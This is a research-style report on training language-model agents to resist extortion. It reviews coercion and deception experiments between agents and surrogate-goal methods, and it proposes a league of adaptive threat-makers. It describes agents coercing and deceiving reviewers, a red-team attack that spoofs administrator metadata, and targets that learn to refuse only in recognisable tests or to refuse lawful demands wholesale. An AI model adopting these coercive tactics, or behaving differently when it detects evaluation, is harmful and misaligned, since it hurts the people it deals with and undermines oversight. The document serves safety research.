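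Threat-makers would also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. If they earn reward whenever the target pays, they have a reason to make demands that the judge doesn't label as threats. They might stop announcing the harm and just cause it after each refusal, as in implicit extortion. Developers can check for some of these failures with a second judge not used in training. Liu and colleagues did this for jailbreaks and found that most of their safety gains remained.

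The bonus also hides the real loss from refusing. With a bonus of 4, a refused threat counts as −1 in the training reward, but the target's owner still loses 5. If 10% of episodes include a threat that no refusal could have deterred, the owner loses an average of 0.5 per episode if the target refuses and 0.2 if it pays. Developers would have to track the payoffs without the bonus to notice this.

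### Letting payoffs select refusal

The alternative is to use no bonus and arrange training so that refusing earns more reward than giving in. The target would then learn from how others respond, and nobody would have to label each demand.

Training with repeated demands could help the target distinguish threats from warnings. Suppose an agent can repeat a demand five times, and the target loses 10 if it complies every time. A selective threat-maker gives up after one refusal, so the target loses only 5 by refusing. Someone who issues a warning gains from carrying it out and has no reason to stop, so the target loses 25 by refusing. If the target can tell the two apart, it learns to refuse the threat and comply with the warning. It could learn the same distinction when nobody announces the harm in advance.

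However, a target that learns only from payoffs cannot distinguish a threat from a lawful fine. If the authorities give up on people who never pay, it will refuse fines too. A direct reward could prevent this if the judge labelled fines correctly.

Selection by payoffs also requires that enough threat-makers respond to refusals and that training count the later benefit of refusing, neither of which the direct reward needs. Otherwise the target learns to give in. Even if training succeeds, the target may learn to refuse only when threat-makers can see its record, and to give in to anyone it can't deter. That would be the right result if the developers wanted to minimise its losses, but not if they wanted an agent that refuses every threat.

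The published evidence favours rewarding refusal directly, since every system in this section rewards resistance and none relies on deterrence to select for it. Developers could then use adaptive threat-makers to test whether refusal is worthwhile. They could train the target with a bonus for refusing, remove the bonus, and continue with leader–follower training. With the graded threat-makers described earlier, at a sensitivity of k = 1, a target that refused more than 40% of threats when the bonus ended would refuse more as training continued. If the developers returned to ordinary per-episode reward instead, the same target would drift back to giving in.

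## Language-model agents facing threats: coercion tests and surrogate goals

Whether deterrence can strengthen a target's refusal depends on how often the target already refuses, and recent tests give a rough idea of that rate for today's language models. The models usually rejected demands backed by threats, but they also had other reasons to refuse and faced no real loss for doing so.

### Threats against a reviewer

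*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one language-model agent can persuade, deceive or coerce another into a bad decision. In three of its five environments, a proposer asks a reviewer to approve something that should fail review: a product feature that breaks European data protection law, code with a known type of flaw, or a scientific report that departs from its pre-registered plan.

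The proposer and the reviewer each send up to four messages. In the coercion runs, the proposer also has tools that can hurt the reviewer or a person named in the scenario, for instance by filing a complaint about the reviewer's performance. The reviewer sees an alert whenever the proposer uses one of these tools, which makes the threats credible. Six models played the proposer and three played the reviewer (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini). Each pair ran every scenario 100 times with the proposer instructed to coerce the reviewer and 100 times with no instruction to influence the reviewer.

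Reviewers approved 14% of requests in the coercion runs and about 8% in the runs without influence. The other two instructions had larger effects:

| Change in approval rate, in percentage points | Coerce | Persuade | Deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection review | −0.7 | +16.2 | +36.9 |
| Code review | +13.9 | +27.4 | +31.4 |
| Methodology review | +8.6 | +10.4 | +13.6 |
| All three | +5.7 | +18.9 | +31.2 |

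The data protection result for coercion is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The coercion figures also include runs in which the proposer refused to coerce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its runs as proposer and Claude Opus 4.6 in 26%, while the other four models hardly ever refused.

### Whether the threat causes the approval

The 5.7-point rise measures the effect of instructing the proposer to coerce, not of threats alone. A run without influence ends at the reviewer's first decision, whereas a coercive proposer can keep trying after a rejection, which gives the reviewer more chances to approve. At the reviewer's first reply, the difference was only 0.7 points. Proposers who made threats also usually argued their case, and 42% of coercion runs contained a false claim.

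Smith and colleagues estimated that threats themselves raised approvals by 9.5 points, by comparing how much the instruction raised approvals with how much it raised the number of threats. The method assumes that the instruction affects the reviewer only through threats, but approvals also rose in coercion runs where the proposer made no threat. Allowing for that lowers the estimate to about 6 points.

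Other comparisons suggest an even smaller effect. By the study's counts, reviewers approved about 14% of requests in coercion runs, whether or not the run included a threat. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never threatened a reviewer, yet it won approval as often (18%) as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98% of its runs. Proposers differ in how well they argue, so neither comparison is conclusive.

The reviewers' own explanations also do not establish whether the threats caused them to give way. In the messages approving a request after a threat, 71 sentences mentioned the threat or its consequences, and none gave it as a reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have persuaded the reviewers, or may have given them a way to concede without appearing to back down. The present evidence shows more clearly that reviewers give way after threats than that they do so because of them.

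When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and said it had no bearing on the decision 77% of the time. No reviewer rejected a request *because* of the coercion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the coercion and called it irrelevant in nearly every rejection, while GPT-5.4 mini named it in 60% of its rejections and called it irrelevant in 53%. In 13% of its rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that approving under coercion would itself be a failure.

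The reviewer decides as it would have if nobody had threatened it, rather than refusing in order to deter later threats. This policy can also deter threats if threat-makers know about it, because a threat then gets them nothing more than a plain request would.

### Bargaining and simulated crises

Refusing was more clearly harmful in another of Smith and colleagues' environments, where two agents negotiated a meeting time and both did badly if they failed to agree. Coercive agents got their preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, and fair negotiators in 2.7%. But 44.7% of the coercive runs ended with no meeting. Coercive agents averaged only about 0.04 more than fair ones on a scale where the preferred slot scores 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and no deal 0.

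Most of the failed negotiations had Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. A threat-maker that learned from these scores might press the models that conceded and settle for a compromise with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Deterrence requires threat-makers to be selective in this way. However, agents with the coercive instruction did at least as well when they made no threat, so threats may not explain their success. The coercion runs were also limited to eight turns instead of twelve, which probably raised the number that ended without a deal.

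Language models also turn down unfair offers that would have left them better off. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies of the ultimatum game in which models, like people, rejected low offers unless the instructions told them to act as purely rational maximisers. The resemblance to people varied with the model and the prompt. Models therefore seem somewhat willing to refuse at a loss before any special training, but a sentence in the prompt can remove that willingness, and training on per-episode reward might well remove it too.

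In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne's study of simulated nuclear crises, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 rarely backed down under attack. Across 21 games, a model used tactical nuclear weapons on 28 turns where its opponent had a chance to respond, and the opponent de-escalated after four of them. The sample is small and the opponents were responding to force already used, so the result is weak evidence of how models respond to threats alone.

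GPT-5.2's actions repeatedly fell short of what it had signalled, and Claude, playing against it, cited this pattern in concluding that GPT-5.2 lacked resolve. This bears more directly on deterrence, because a language model can evidently use an opponent's past behaviour much as the competitors in the chain-store models do.

### Threats that cost the model nothing

Samancioglu (2025) placed threats in prompts and analysed 3,390 responses from Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. Some answers became worse and others improved considerably, so threatening words can change a model's output. However, the models faced no consequences for ignoring the threats.

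Smith and colleagues' reviewers faced consequences within the scenario, but a complaint on file did not reduce any reward, and the conversation ended soon after the final decision. The test therefore had no equivalent of the −5 for refusing in the threat game, or of the threats that might follow a payment. The reviewers rejected 86% of requests that came with a threat. This is above the 40% needed with the graded threat-makers at k = 1, but it does not estimate the refusal rate r for a demand that the model would otherwise have no rule for rejecting. The reviewers rejected about 92% of requests even without any influence, and according to one reviewer's message, the code review policy also required it to disregard business pressure and organisational consequences.

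Smith and colleagues add that their test gives proposers power over the reviewer, which assumes a badly designed review process, and that they didn't control for models recognising that they were being tested. A model might resist a fictional complaint but still give in when refusing would put its task at risk.

Bargaining experiments can score outcomes. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) gave 216 people, language-model agents and specialised Bayesian agents the same randomised sets of coloured chips to trade for their own gain. But a player who turns down a trade keeps its chips. To learn whether a model keeps refusing when it loses something by doing so, researchers would have to deduct points for refusing and keep training the model on the results.

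### Surrogate goals

An owner could also try to make threats harmless even when someone carries them out, by giving the agent a surrogate goal. This is an extra aim that the owner doesn't otherwise care about, meant to draw threats away from what the owner does care about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

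Suppose a competitor threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about the competitor burning $100 of its own money as about the advertising. The competitor can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If Bob's agent refuses and the competitor carries out the threat, the competitor loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

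In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn as much money as the rumours would cost. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

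They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- A three-step method asks the model to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
- A variant of the three-step method uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.
- End-to-end fine-tuning trains the model to answer surrogate threats as it answers ordinary ones.

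#### What the models did by default

In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, so there was no behaviour for a surrogate goal to copy. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Before testing these methods, Oesterheld and colleagues therefore added instructions telling the models to always give in to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones.

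The later rates of giving in partly reflect these instructions, so they cannot serve as a baseline refusal rate either. The early trials suggest that the baseline varies greatly between models, and that a target may not notice whether a threat would do any harm. The models in the study, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also well behind current ones.

#### How closely the responses matched

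For each scenario, Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 answers to estimate how often a model gave in. Their main measure was the average, over all scenarios, of

(p_surrogate − p_ordinary)²,

where p_surrogate is the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat with the method in place, and p_ordinary is the probability of giving in to the ordinary threat without it. Small samples exaggerate this difference. If a model gave in to both threats exactly half the time, two sets of 20 answers would still show an average squared difference of 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this error, so a very good match can score slightly below zero.

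| | Simple prompt | Three steps | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate threats treated like ordinary ones | Much worse than the others | Close second | Best |
| Response to ordinary threats | Changed | Essentially unchanged | Essentially unchanged |
| Response to pointless threats | Inconsistent between models | Good | Good |
| Change when money burns without a threat | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | 1 to 5 points | About 9 points |
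| General ability tests | Worse for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The row on money burning without a threat comes from 1,216 further scenarios, which test whether the model tries to prevent money burning in general, for example by campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The three-step method had the fewest side effects because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers the original question. Its main failure was with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

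On other tests, the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse, apparently because it refused more questions. The prompt also lowered a few models' scores for truthfulness. GPT-4's ability scores stayed about the same, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and values.

Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, training on 69 scenarios and testing on the other 32. Training the model to respond to surrogate threats worked better with its own answers to ordinary threats as examples than with answers from GPT-4. This training teaches the model to copy a fixed pattern of behaviour, so it needs no threat-makers or deterrence.

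The tests also had no threat-makers, so the results show that a model can respond to both kinds of threat in the same way, but not that a threat-maker would choose the harmless one. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind.

### Deflecting compared with refusing

In the threat game, a target with a surrogate goal still acts as though it loses 5 when the threat-maker carries out the threat. The threat-maker burns 1 and the owner loses nothing. Suppose the target refuses half of all threats, and compare it with one that always refuses:

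| | Always refuses | Refuses half, no surrogate goal | Refuses half, surrogate goal works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-maker's average gain from threatening | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Owner's loss when the threat-maker carries out a threat | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Owner's average if threatened | −5 | −3.5 | −1 |
| Owner's average if the threat-maker knows the policy and plays a best response | 0 | −3.5 | −1 |

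Refusal removes the incentive to threaten only if the threat-maker expects the target to refuse at least two thirds of the time. A surrogate goal doesn't change the incentive, but it works only if the threat-maker believes that the target cares as much about the burned money as about real harm. If the threat-maker doubts this, it can make the ordinary threat, and the owner is no worse off than without the surrogate goal. By contrast, if the threat-maker doubts that a committed refuser will refuse, the result is a real threat and a loss of 5.

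Oesterheld and colleagues see two further advantages of deflecting threats over never giving in. Deflection doesn't harm the other side, and the owner need not judge whether that side is likely to make threats. Some threat-makers might threaten more freely, though, if they had to destroy only their own money.

If the agent treats the two threats equally, the threat-maker also has no reason to prefer the harmless surrogate threat. The owner could make the agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats, for example by having it refuse 60% of them and 50% of surrogate threats. The threat-maker then gains 0.2 on average from an ordinary threat and 0.5 from a surrogate threat. But a threat-maker that loses less than 0.5 by carrying out the real harm, instead of the usual 1, would still choose the ordinary threat. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this kind of private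 information as a key obstacle, because the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to make.

A threat-maker might also threaten the original goal and the surrogate goal at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns against a surrogate goal that overlaps with the original. If the surrogate were "prevent murder", a single death threat would target both. Even if the goals were separate, someone who wanted to make the largest possible threat could combine threats against each.

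*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which covers changes to bargaining that leave every side better off, notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. Developers might therefore need to give a target its surrogate goal before training it to refuse threats.

Per-episode reward would undermine deflection too. If the reward counts only the owner's real losses, refusing a surrogate threat earns 0 and paying earns −2, so the target learns to refuse surrogate threats while giving in to ordinary ones. Threat-makers would then go back to ordinary threats. If the reward instead counts the burned money as a loss of 5, the target learns to pay under both kinds of threat. The threat-maker never has to carry out a threat, so the surrogate goal saves the owner nothing.

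## A design for a league of threat-makers

No published experiment appears to have trained a target against threat-makers that learn from its refusals. The closest, by Weis and colleagues, used a mixed pool of learning and fixed opponents but included no threats. The following design is therefore a proposal. It combines parts that worked in separate cases, but nobody has shown that they work together. The numbers are calculated from the threat game.

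The design has two conflicting requirements. Threat-makers must respond to the target's refusals before the target earns reward, because refusing a threat-maker that cannot respond never earns the target more than giving in. But training must also include a few threats that no refusal could have prevented, because the target will meet some of these in real use.

### Who is in the league

The main agent is the target. Each of its training episodes consists of 20 encounters with other members of the league.

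- **Main threat-makers** take up 12 encounters. They train only against the current target and often restart, like AlphaStar's main exploiters, so they keep looking for new ways to get paid.
- **League threat-makers** take up three. They train against every saved version of the target, some of which pay and some of which refuse, and so learn to tell from a record which targets are worth threatening.
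- **Honest parties** take up four. Two give warnings, one makes an offer and one imposes a lawful fine.
- **An undeterrable attacker** takes up the last. It threatens whatever the record shows.

The target loses 2 if it complies with a warning or a fine and 5 if it ignores it, just as with a threat. It gains 1 if it accepts the offer. The official who imposes the fine always enforces it, even against a target that has never paid one.

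The official and the undeterrable attacker therefore behave the same way, and the target can treat them differently only if they look different. The fine should carry a credential that the training program issues and threat-makers cannot copy. The undeterrable attacker should look like any other threat-maker, because if the target could recognise it, the target would learn to give in to it and the other threat-makers would learn to imitate it.

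```
start with:
  a target that refuses about 80% of threats
  saved targets: some pay, some refuse, some do both

repeat:
  train league threat-makers on the saved targets      (reward: own gain)
  restart main threat-makers; train them briefly
    on the current target                              (reward: own gain)

  empty the record
  for each of 20 encounters, in random order:
    opponent makes a trial demand; target answers      (no reward)
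    add the answer to the record; clear target's memory
    opponent reads the record and decides what to do
    target complies or refuses                         (real payoffs)
    the rules carry out every refused threat
    add the answer to the record; clear target's memory

  credit each answer with all later payoffs in the episode
  update the target; sometimes save a copy
```

The trial demand serves the same purpose as the unrewarded opening question in leader–follower training. In their *Space Invaders* experiment, Gerstgrasser and Parkes had the follower question the leader immediately before each trade instead of at the start of the episode. Placing trial demands immediately before real ones, and wording them the same way, makes it harder for the target to tell the two apart.

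A target that gives in to every threat loses 32 per episode to the 16 threat-makers. One that always refuses loses 5, all to the undeterrable attacker, provided the other 15 leave it alone after it refuses their trial demands.

### Which settings select refusal

| Choice | Selects paying | Selects refusing | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-maker's reward | The target's loss | Its own gain, with a loss for each refused threat | AlphaStar's exploiters, whose reward would make refusers the best victims |
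| What it sees of the record | Nothing, or answers too unreliable to act on | The target's recent answers to committed threats | Chain-store models and the evolutionary ultimatum game |
| How fast it adapts | Only after the target has earned its reward | Between the target's answer and its reward | Gerstgrasser and Parkes |
| Span of the target's credit | One real threat | From the trial demand to the end of the episode | Gerstgrasser and Parkes; Meulemans and colleagues |
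| Opponent weighting | Most games against whoever hurts the target most | Fixed shares | Vinyals and colleagues, whose weighting approximates max-min |
| Frozen players | Copies that threaten regardless of the record | Copies that still read the record | PSRO on the threat game; Gerstgrasser and Parkes |
| Starting refusal rate | Below about 20% | Above about 20%, or 40% if threat-makers respond gradually | The graded-response calculation |

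#### Reward and variety

Threat-makers need to earn their own gains, since an exploiter that earned whatever the target lost would profit from refusals. Other additions to their reward can also undermine deterrence. Vinyals and colleagues kept AlphaStar's play varied by giving agents extra reward for following strategies sampled from human games. A designer might similarly give a threat-maker a bonus v for making an assigned kind of threat. Its expected gain from threatening would then be

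2 + v − 3r,

where r is the target's refusal rate. A bonus of 0.4 raises the rate needed for deterrence from 67% to 80%, and with a bonus of 1 or more, even a target that always refuses cannot make threats unprofitable. Assigning the kind of threat without paying for it would avoid this.

An invalid threat should earn the threat-maker −1 or less. In *GPT-Red*, an invalid attack earns 0. With the same rule here, where a refused threat earns −1, a threat-maker would score higher by making an invalid threat than by making a valid one that the target refuses.

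#### Record and adaptation

The record has to describe the target as it is now, so it starts empty in each episode. Answers from before the target's last update could mislead threat-makers. The record should list refusals as well as payments, and note which threats the threat-maker had committed to carrying out.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes distinguish opponent-shaping methods from leader–follower methods. Opponent-shaping methods such as LOLA let other agents learn only a little between updates, in order to exploit the way they learn. Leader–follower methods let the other agents adapt fully, in order to find a policy that holds up however much they adapt. A threat league needs a policy that holds up in this way, so its threat-makers should adapt fully between updates to that policy.

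However, a main threat-maker that trained for too long against one target would learn the target's refusal rate and stop using its trial answers. The target would then get no credit for refusing, because a refusal would not change the threat-maker's decision. Each main threat-maker should therefore restart from a version trained against targets with many refusal rates, and its further training should focus on how to threaten rather than whom to threaten.

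#### Unresponsive opponents

Freezing a threat-maker's parameters does no harm if its behaviour still depends on the record. The follower that Gerstgrasser and Parkes trained in advance worked this way.

Refusing earns more than paying as long as no more than six of the 16 threat-makers are unresponsive, because a refuser loses 5 per episode to each unresponsive one, while a payer loses 32 however many there are. The undeterrable attacker counts as one of the six. The other five could be frozen copies that always threaten, threat-makers that have not finished adapting, or ones that misread the record. Because all of these count toward the same limit, a league can fail even when each problem looks small by itself.

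Prioritised sampling would quickly use up this allowance, because it would give the undeterrable attacker nearly all the games. Fixed shares prevent that.

#### Credit and the starting rate

The target has to receive credit for a trial refusal when the threat that would have followed does not come. If every responsive threat-maker goes by the latest trial answer, the target's average reward per encounter from threats is

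−0.75(1 − r)(2 + 3r) − 0.05(2 + 3r).

The slope is 0.75(6r − 1) − 0.15, where the first term covers the 15 responsive threat-makers and the second covers the undeterrable attacker. The slope is positive when r exceeds 20%. Without the undeterrable attacker, it would be positive when r exceeds one sixth, or about 16.7%.

Clearing the target's memory between answers is also meant to stop it from adapting to its opponent during an episode. The prisoner's dilemma experiments showed that an agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion.

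The rejection rates that Smith and colleagues found under coercion don't guarantee a good start to the league. Developers would do better to train the target beforehand, with examples or a bonus, to refuse about 80% of committed threats, and to remove any bonus before the league begins. Gerstgrasser and Parkes suggest that reshaping the leader's reward could speed up learning without losing the guarantee, as long as the same policy remains best.

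### Learning that threats are bluffs

Under the design's rules, every refused threat is carried out. If the threat-maker could choose, it would get 0 for backing down and −1 for following through, so training it to maximize its own gain within an encounter would teach it to bluff.

Let p be the share of refused threats that threat-makers carry out. Refusing costs the target 5p on average, and paying costs 2. Refusing is therefore better within a single encounter whenever

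p < 0.4.

At p = 0.2, for example, the target loses 1 by refusing and 2 by paying. Ordinary per-episode reward would be enough to raise its refusal rate quickly. The training curve would look like a success, but the target might have learned only that most threats are bluffs.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 threats are bluffs and 20 are committed, and that the target can tell them apart. If it refuses all of them, it loses 100. If it refuses the bluffs and gives in to the committed threats, it loses 40, so it learns to do that. Its overall refusal rate is 80%, above the two thirds needed for deterrence, even though it never refuses a committed threat.

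Threat-makers would soon learn this, because a bluff earns them nothing and a committed threat earns 2. Once they all commit, the target's refusal rate falls from 80% to zero. If the target cannot tell bluffs from committed threats, the fall takes longer, because the target first has to learn that threat-makers now follow through.

Bluffs also make deterrence harder. A threat-maker that follows through a fifth of the time gains by threatening unless the target refuses more than 91% of threats. One that never follows through loses nothing by threatening, so it has no reason to stop even if the target always refuses.

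Developers should therefore keep p at 1 for most of training and measure refusal of committed threats separately. A few bluffs would make the league more realistic, but developers should count them as a separate kind of encounter.

### Losing refusal after threats stop

The second failure occurs after the league appears to have worked. In training without trial demands, the slope of the target's reward with respect to its refusal rate is −3q, where q is the threat rate. Once threats have stopped, the slope is zero and nothing maintains the refusal rate, so any leftover threats lower it.

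Suppose the target refuses 95% of threats, and each update changes its refusal rate by one tenth of the slope. If the undeterrable attacker appears in one encounter out of 20, q is 0.05 and the refusal rate falls by 1.5 percentage points per update. After 19 updates the rate is below two thirds, and the other 15 threat-makers start threatening again. Threats now occur in 80% of encounters, so the rate falls by 24 points per update and reaches zero after three more updates.

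Making leftover threats rarer only delays this. With threats in 1% of encounters, the slow decline takes 95 updates instead of 19. Developers who stopped watching after 50 updates would think refusal was stable.

More random exploration doesn't solve the problem either. Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved that a leader can fail to learn retaliation even if it sometimes tries actions at random, because the follower responds to the leader's whole policy rather than to a single action.

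Trial demands prevent the decline if they continue after real threats have stopped. At a refusal rate of 95%, the slope with trial demands is about +3.4 per encounter, compared with −0.15 without them. The league therefore has to keep including trial demands even when threats hardly ever occur in its rewarded encounters.

For the period after the league ends, AlphaStar offers another safeguard. Vinyals and colleagues penalised agents throughout training for departing from the network that imitated human players. A target could have a similar penalty for departing from a saved version of itself that refuses at a rate r₀. One standard form is

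λ[r ln(r/r₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − r₀))],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If both the penalty and the payoff apply only when a threat arrives, the refusal rate settles where

ln(r/(1 − r)) = ln(r₀/(1 − r₀)) − 3/λ.

With r₀ at 95% and λ = 2, the target still refuses 81% of threats, which is enough for deterrence. With λ = 1 it refuses only 49%, and threats return. How often threats arrive doesn't affect this result. But the penalty preserves whatever policy the saved version had, so applying it to a target that gives in to threats would make refusal harder to learn.

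### Side effects

#### Refusing warnings and fines

A target that complies with every demand in the 20 encounters scores −37. One that refuses everything, including the offer, scores −20, and one that refuses only threats scores −10. The league therefore rewards distinguishing threats from other demands, but a target that starts out complying gains more by learning to refuse everything (17 points) than by then learning to make exceptions (10 points). Training could easily stop at blanket refusal if the exceptions are hard to recognise.

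Threat-makers would also try to pass as honest parties. In one test in *GPT-Red*, the attacker got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut an item's price to $0.50 by faking metadata so that its message seemed to come from a trusted administrator. A threat-maker might disguise its demand as a fine in the same way.

If the credential is not secure, the target has to treat real and forged fines alike. Paying costs 2 each time, while refusing costs 5 for each real fine and, once the forgers give up, nothing for each forgery. When forgeries make up more than 60% of apparent fines, the target does better by refusing them all, including the lawful ones. Below 60%, it keeps paying the forgers, which encourages more forgery.

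Deception swayed Smith and colleagues' reviewers far more than coercion did, and they note that robustness to open pressure offers little assurance against deception. A threat league might therefore push its threat-makers towards lying. Developers should record false claims separately from threats, so that a decline in threats does not hide a rise in lying.

#### Learning to threaten

A language-model target would read thousands of skilled threats and might start using them, even if it shares no parameters with the threat-makers. Developers could test for this by giving the target the proposer's role in Smith and colleagues' environments before and after league training.

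The baseline for this test is low. Across all the environments, Claude Opus 4.6 expressed a threat in 17 of 2,221 coercion runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240, even though the instructions told them to coerce. Counting explicit threats would be safer than counting uses of punitive tools, because some of those uses may be routine. In the three review environments, both models used such tools in about a quarter of their runs, but almost always to log a code review as blocking a release.

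League training could also make the target a worse negotiator. In the scheduling environment, 34.9% of negotiations with a proposer told to persuade ended without a meeting, most often because the proposer turned down a compromise that Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered. A target that learned to hold firm might start turning down compromises too, so tests should include ordinary bargaining in which nobody makes a threat.

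#### Refusing only in the league

As in leader–follower training, a target that can tell rehearsal from play gains by refusing threats in rehearsal and giving in during play. Here, doing so raises its payoff by 3 whenever it meets the undeterrable attacker. A penalty of more than 3 for each such switch would remove the incentive, but the target would then refuse real threats partly to avoid the penalty, and not only because refusing deters attackers.

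The target might also recognise the league, perhaps from the unusual number of threats or the wording of the demands. To check, developers could train a separate classifier to distinguish league episodes from ordinary tasks using only what the target sees. If the classifier succeeds, the target probably could too. Smith and colleagues point out that recognising a test could make models more cautious, or less cautious if they realise that nothing serious will follow. A high refusal rate in a recognisable test is therefore hard to interpret.

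#### Harm from undeterrable attackers

In this league, the target loses 3 more per episode by refusing the undeterrable attacker than by giving in, but it saves 30 by deterring the other 15 threat-makers. In real use, if threat-makers can't see the target's record or don't care about it, the target still takes the extra loss but doesn't get the saving.

Whether refusing is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a threat can do. With one undeterrable attacker among the 16 threat-makers, refusing is better only while the harm is below 32, the amount lost by giving in to all 16. If the harm were 40 instead of 5, the agent would lose more by refusing.

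Some of the harm may also fall on other people. In Smith and colleagues' review environments, three proposer models used a tool that raised the risk of harm to a named person in 64% to 91% of their coercion runs. Developers would have to decide how much of that harm to count in the target's reward.

One response is to let the target pass severe threats to a human. Oesterheld and colleagues mention an agent that could write to the police, though the models they tested could only give in or not. But if the humans usually gave in, threat-makers would learn to make their threats severe enough to be passed on.

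### Testing the trained target

For the evaluation, developers would freeze the target and stop all rewards. In the main test, they would train new threat-makers from scratch against the frozen target, as in the Go experiments. If the new threat-makers average more than 0 per committed threat, extortion is profitable.

The league should also keep some kinds of threat out of training entirely. Smith and colleagues' coercion runs suggest how to divide threats into kinds. Proposers imposed a penalty on the reviewer in 65% of the runs, stated an explicit condition in 54%, escalated in 44% and threatened a third party in 40%. A league could leave third-party threats out of training and use them only in the test. For the kinds it does train on, it could follow *GPT-Red*, where OpenAI measured how often each attack succeeded, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half.

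Another test would run late threat-makers against saved targets that pay, to show whether the threat-makers were still capable when the threats stopped. If they were, they should still extract payments. OpenAI similarly found that later versions of its attacker were nearly always better at breaking defenders from any stage of training.

The remaining tests use committed threats, bluffs and one-off encounters. In a one-off encounter, the target knows that nobody will see its answer and that it will meet no more threat-makers. The combination of results shows what it has learned:

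| What the target learned | Committed threat, on the record | Committed threat, one-off | Recognisable bluff | Lawful fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To refuse threats in general | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| To protect its record | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| To call bluffs | Pays | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| To refuse every demand | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

If the target gives in to a threat in a one-off encounter, that counts against the design only if the developers wanted it to refuse regardless of who is watching. Each test should also include ordinary tasks that don't resemble the league, in case the target refuses threats only in familiar settings.

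To detect side effects, each threat should be matched with a warning, an offer and a fine that differ from it as little as possible. Standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, like those Oesterheld and colleagues ran, would show whether league training had damaged the target's general abilities.

The tests need enough runs to be informative. With 100 runs per condition for each scenario, the smallest difference Smith and colleagues could reliably detect between two models was about 13 to 25 percentage points. If a target refused all of 300 independent threats, developers could be 95% confident that it gives in to less than about 1% of threats of that kind.

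A control league would test whether the target learns to refuse because refusing deters threats. The only change would be that each threat-maker receives another target's answers instead of those of the target it threatened. The target's refusals would then deter nobody, so training should move it towards giving in. If the target still learns to refuse as often as in the real league, something other than deterrence is producing the refusals, such as bluffs or the lasting effect of the initial training.

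A second comparison would use a target trained with a direct reward for refusing and no adaptive threat-makers. If that target did as well as the league-trained one on every test, the league would have little value as a training method, though its threat-makers could still be useful for evaluation.

The clearest evidence against the design would be a target that starts by refusing 80% of committed threats but learns to pay them, even though every condition in the table of settings holds. The logs would have to show that threat-makers carried out refused threats, that they threatened refusers less often than payers, and that refusers earned more over whole episodes. This result would show that reinforcement learning could not use the advantage of refusing even when the league provided it.
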